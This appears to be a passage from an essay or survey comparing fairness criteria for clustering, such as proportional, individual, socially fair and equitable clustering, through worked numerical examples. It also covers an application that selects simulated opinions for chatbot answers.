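In the 2023 paper, Dickerson and colleagues show that for every k of at least 3, diverse centres can be incompatible with both proportional and individual fairness. To illustrate their construction, suppose 300 people live in three distant towns of 100, and a panel has three seats. Everyone in the first two towns is blue, and the third town has 50 red and 50 green people. If the panel must include all three colours, two members come from the third town and only one from the other two. The blue town without a member has exactly n/k people, so they can block the panel. Kellerhals and Peters point out that proving the result for one criterion would have been enough, because each criterion implies an approximate version of the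 other. This reasoning works for diverse centres, where everyone still uses the nearest centre, but not for balance, which can assign neighbours to different centres.

The two demographic rules, balanced clusters and diverse centres, are compatible. Given a balanced clustering, one can always choose diverse centres while at most doubling the k-center cost, if each cluster may miss its target mix by up to two people. But choosing diverse centres first and then balancing the clusters can raise the cost without limit. *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means* (2026) gives guarantees for both rules together under all three objectives.

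One advantage of distance-based criteria is that a clustering whose k centres bring everyone's distance to the nearest centre to zero is always proportionally and individually fair, even though it may be neither balanced nor diverse.

### Equal average cost

Socially fair clustering minimises the average distance of whichever group has the highest average, or the average squared distance in the k-means version. In the example with 300 people along a road, suppose the 100 people in the suburb are one group and the 200 townspeople are the other. With parks at 0, 20 and 1000.5, the average distance is 0 for the suburb and 0.5 for the townspeople. If each town has its own park, only one is left for the suburb, and the suburb's average is at least 10. Socially fair clustering therefore gives the suburb two parks and the towns one, even though at least one of the towns can block any such plan.

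The 2024 critique argues that neither balance nor equal cost reliably makes people better off. In its model, a person's benefit depends on the distance to the centre and on the outcome that comes with the cluster, such as the quality of a school or the pay of the jobs advertised to the cluster's members.

One of its examples has two regions with equally many people of each colour. People value short trips and mixed clusters, so let a person's benefit be 3 minus the distance in kilometres, plus up to 3 for an even mix. Mixing the colours requires a trip of 7 km in the first region and at most 2 km in the second. If every cluster is balanced, people in the first region get at most −1 and those in the second at most 5, so the average is at most 2. Socially fair clustering keeps the colours apart, and everyone gets at most 2. Mixing the colours only in the second region gives an average of at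 least 3.

Proportional fairness cannot cause such detours, because everyone uses the nearest centre. But like the other two rules, it ignores differences in quality between centres.

### Two meanings of "individual fairness"

In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, and this is what "individual fairness" usually means in machine learning. Anderson, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Individual Fairness in Clustering*, apply this idea to clustering by giving each person a lottery over the centres. The more similar two people are, the less their lotteries may differ. One way to measure the difference is to add up the gaps between the two people's probabilities for each centre and divide by two, which gives 0 for identical lotteries and 1 for lotteries with no centre in common.

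Suppose there are centres at 0 and 10 km along a road, and two neighbours live at 4.9 and 5.1 km. If both use the nearest centre, they go to different ones, so the difference between their assignments is 1. This hardly matters if the centres are parks, since each neighbour travels 4.9 km. By the triangle inequality, two people's distances to their nearest centres never differ by more than the distance between their homes. But if the centres are schools of different quality, the neighbours may have good reason to complain, and neither proportional fairness nor the fair radius takes differences in quality into account.

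Similar treatment is also possible when everyone is badly served. Giving everybody the same lottery always satisfies Anderson and colleagues' condition. If two towns of 100 people are 50 km apart and each has a centre, assigning every resident to a centre by coin toss satisfies the condition but makes the average trip 25 km. Jung and colleagues' individual fairness entitles each person to a nearby centre, whereas Dwork and colleagues' version requires that similar people be treated similarly, however badly. Anderson and colleagues consider the two not directly comparable.

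Their algorithm takes the centres from an ordinary clustering method, then finds the lotteries that minimise the expected clustering objective within the limits. If the ordinary method is within a factor ρ of the k-median optimum, the expected objective is at most ρ + 2 times that of the best solution that treats similar people similarly. A single draw may still separate two similar people, so the approach best suits repeated decisions, such as a series of product recommendations.

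Equitable clustering, a stricter version, requires a person's distance to their assigned centre to be at most α times that of anyone similar to them. The 2024 critique shows how this can backfire. Suppose five people live along a road, two next door to each other at each end and one in the middle, and three centres can be placed at their homes. If one neighbour uses a centre at their own home, their distance is 0, so the other's must be 0 too. One optimal equitable solution under k-center assigns everyone to a centre at the middle person's home. Under proportional fairness, the two neighbours at either end could block this solution, because a centre at one of their homes would be much closer for both.

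### Groups that nobody listed

A fairness rule that covers only listed groups, such as women and older people, can treat each group well on average and still treat older women badly. Some research on classification therefore protects a large family of overlapping subgroups, such as every combination of age, sex and race. Another approach, fairness without demographic data, limits the average error for every possible group above a certain size. Chen and colleagues consider proportional fairness similar to both because it also protects groups that were not specified in advance.

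Unlike the second approach, proportional fairness does not consider how badly off a group is. In the example with ten centres, nine villages and nine hermits, the quota is 100 people. Suppose the hermits live 300 km away and the planner wants to keep the average distance low for every group of 100. If each hermit has a centre and the villages share one, the worst-off 100 people travel 2 km each. If every village has a centre and the hermits share one, the worst-off 100 include eight hermits who travel 300 km, so their average is 24 km. The planner would choose the first plan, even though the residents of any village without a centre can block it.

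### Do people want a nearby centre?

The argument for proportional fairness has four premises:

1. People want a centre near them.
2. A group earns a centre when it has n/k members.
3. A group has a claim only if one location would be better for every member.
4. The distance d measures what people care about.

The first premise is hard to dispute for parks, and it is plausible when the centres are opinions. Cookson and colleagues give the example of a moderator who can put only k of the audience's questions to a speaker. People whose question the moderator leaves out would at least like to hear a similar one. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) presents five statements on abortion, each of which should represent 20% of the US population. Three are clearly pro-choice, one is pro-life, and one expresses discomfort with abortion but supports allowing it in cases of special hardship. This roughly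 matches polls in which 63% of Americans say abortion should be legal in all or most cases. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses proportionally fair clustering to choose principles for AI systems from constitutions that stakeholders wrote.

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots. When a user asks a contentious question, the chatbot queries simulations of real people and combines their answers. Querying every simulation would be slow and expensive, so a cheaper model first predicts where each answer would lie in a space of opinions. A variant of Aziz and colleagues' budget algorithm then picks k simulations to query.

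The researchers tested the method on simulations of 310 participants in a discussion of the 2024 US campus protests and of 300 users of a Reddit forum for personal advice. For every k from 3 to 10, the method met a proportionality standard on more questions than k-means or random choice did. The standard is stricter than proportionally representative fairness. It requires that if ℓ·n/k people are within some distance of one unselected answer, at least ℓ selected answers are within that distance of someone in the group.

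Whether a list of opinions should be proportional depends on its purpose. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) contrasts proportionality with coverage, which maximizes the number of people who approve of at least one statement. Suppose 60 of 100 participants share one view, four groups of ten each hold a different one, and there is room for five statements. Coverage gives every view one statement, while proportionality gives the majority three and leaves two of the small groups with none. The coverage list better summarizes the range of views, but the proportional list also shows how common each view is. Proportional fairness allows either list because it guarantees the majority only one nearby statement.

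The premise that people benefit from a closer centre fails when their cluster determines a price or a penalty. Suppose an insurer has 50 customers who cost it 200 euros a year and 50 who cost it 1,000, and it charges each customer the nearer of two prices. If both prices are close to 600 euros, the 50 expensive customers meet the quota, and a price of 1,000 would be closer to what each of them costs. Under proportional fairness, the existing prices would then be unfair to these customers because they pay too little.

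Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people want to be clustered accurately. This can be reasonable even when officials are judging people. *Representativity Fairness in Clustering* (2020) considers officials who read one representative application from each cluster and apply the same decision to the rest. The more an application resembles the representative, the better the decision suits it. But an applicant with a weak case may prefer an inaccurate judgement, so the assumption needs checking for each use of clustering.

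### Why should a claim take n/k people?

Suppose 5% of a population lives in a remote village. With ten centres, a group needs 10% of the population to be entitled to one, so the village is too small. With 20 centres, the quota falls to 5% and the village is entitled to a centre, although nothing about the villagers has changed. When the centres are statements chosen for a list of opinions, their number, k, may be just how many fit on a screen.

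The defence of a higher threshold is that, with ten centres, a 5% threshold would let more separate groups claim a centre than there are centres. Even the Droop quota would be just over 9%.

This shows that no rule can guarantee a centre to every group of 5%, but it doesn't mean this village should go without one. If one of the ten centres is redundant, a planner who uses total distance as a second criterion will move it to the village.

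Raising k to protect smaller groups can also make the guarantee harder to meet. Kraiczy and colleagues found in their experiments that all the methods that did not query every simulation met the guarantee less often as k rose. They suspect that errors in the predicted answers have a larger effect when the groups are small.

### Minorities who live apart

Suppose there are ten parks and ten towns of 100 people, all far apart. In each town, 80 people live in the middle and 20 members of a minority live together 3 km away. Putting a park in the middle of every town is exactly proportionally fair, and also exactly individually fair, since everybody's fair radius is 3 km. The minority makes up a fifth of the population, twice the quota, yet all its members live 3 km from a park while nobody else has to travel.

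The usual defence is that no single park could help 100 members of the minority, so a right to one would be of no use to them. They need a small change in every town, and proportional fairness permits this but does not require it. If each park moves to the halfway point, everyone travels 1.5 km and both groups have the same average. The total distance rises from 600 km to 1,500 km, and the plan is still exactly proportionally fair because no town has 100 people who would all gain from the same move.

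A planner who knows where the minority lives can therefore look for equal group costs among the proportionally fair clusterings. This does not always work, as the example of the suburb and the two towns shows. It also requires knowing group membership, which the 2024 critique notes is often uncertain or unknown in practice, although nearly all group fairness methods assume that the planner knows it.

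### What the distance measures

An audit that measures only distances can't detect that a group's nearby clinic is bad. k-means and individual fairness have the same weakness, so it is not a reason to prefer them to proportional fairness. Defenders can reply that the planner should choose a better distance function d, for example by adding a penalty for poor quality. The guarantees still hold if the new distances obey the triangle inequality.

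For opinions, Kraiczy and colleagues use an embedding model that turns each text into a point in space. Its developers trained it on human preference data so that people tend to agree more with answers closer to their own.

Even so, errors in the distances weaken the guarantee. In Kraiczy and colleagues' theory, opinions are points on a sphere and the angle between two points measures how much they differ. Suppose each simulated answer is at most an angle s from the real person's opinion, and each predicted answer is at most p from the simulated one. If a group of ℓ·n/k people is within an angle t of an unselected answer, at least ℓ selected answers are within

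t + 2s + 4p

of some member of the group. If both errors are 10 degrees, they add 60 degrees to the angle. In this model, an answer 90 degrees from someone's opinion has no value to that person.

Representing a large population with a small sample of simulations weakens the guarantee further. For a list of ten answers and 8 billion people, a random sample of about 9,000 perfect simulations is enough with 95% probability only if a group needs 14% of the population, instead of 10%, to claim an answer. The angle in the guarantee can also be up to four times as large.

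The researchers could measure the prediction error p but not the simulation error s, because they had no data on how much the real participants would have valued each answer. The selected answers represented the simulated participants better than answers chosen by k-means or at random, but the experiments did not test how well the simulations represented the real participants.
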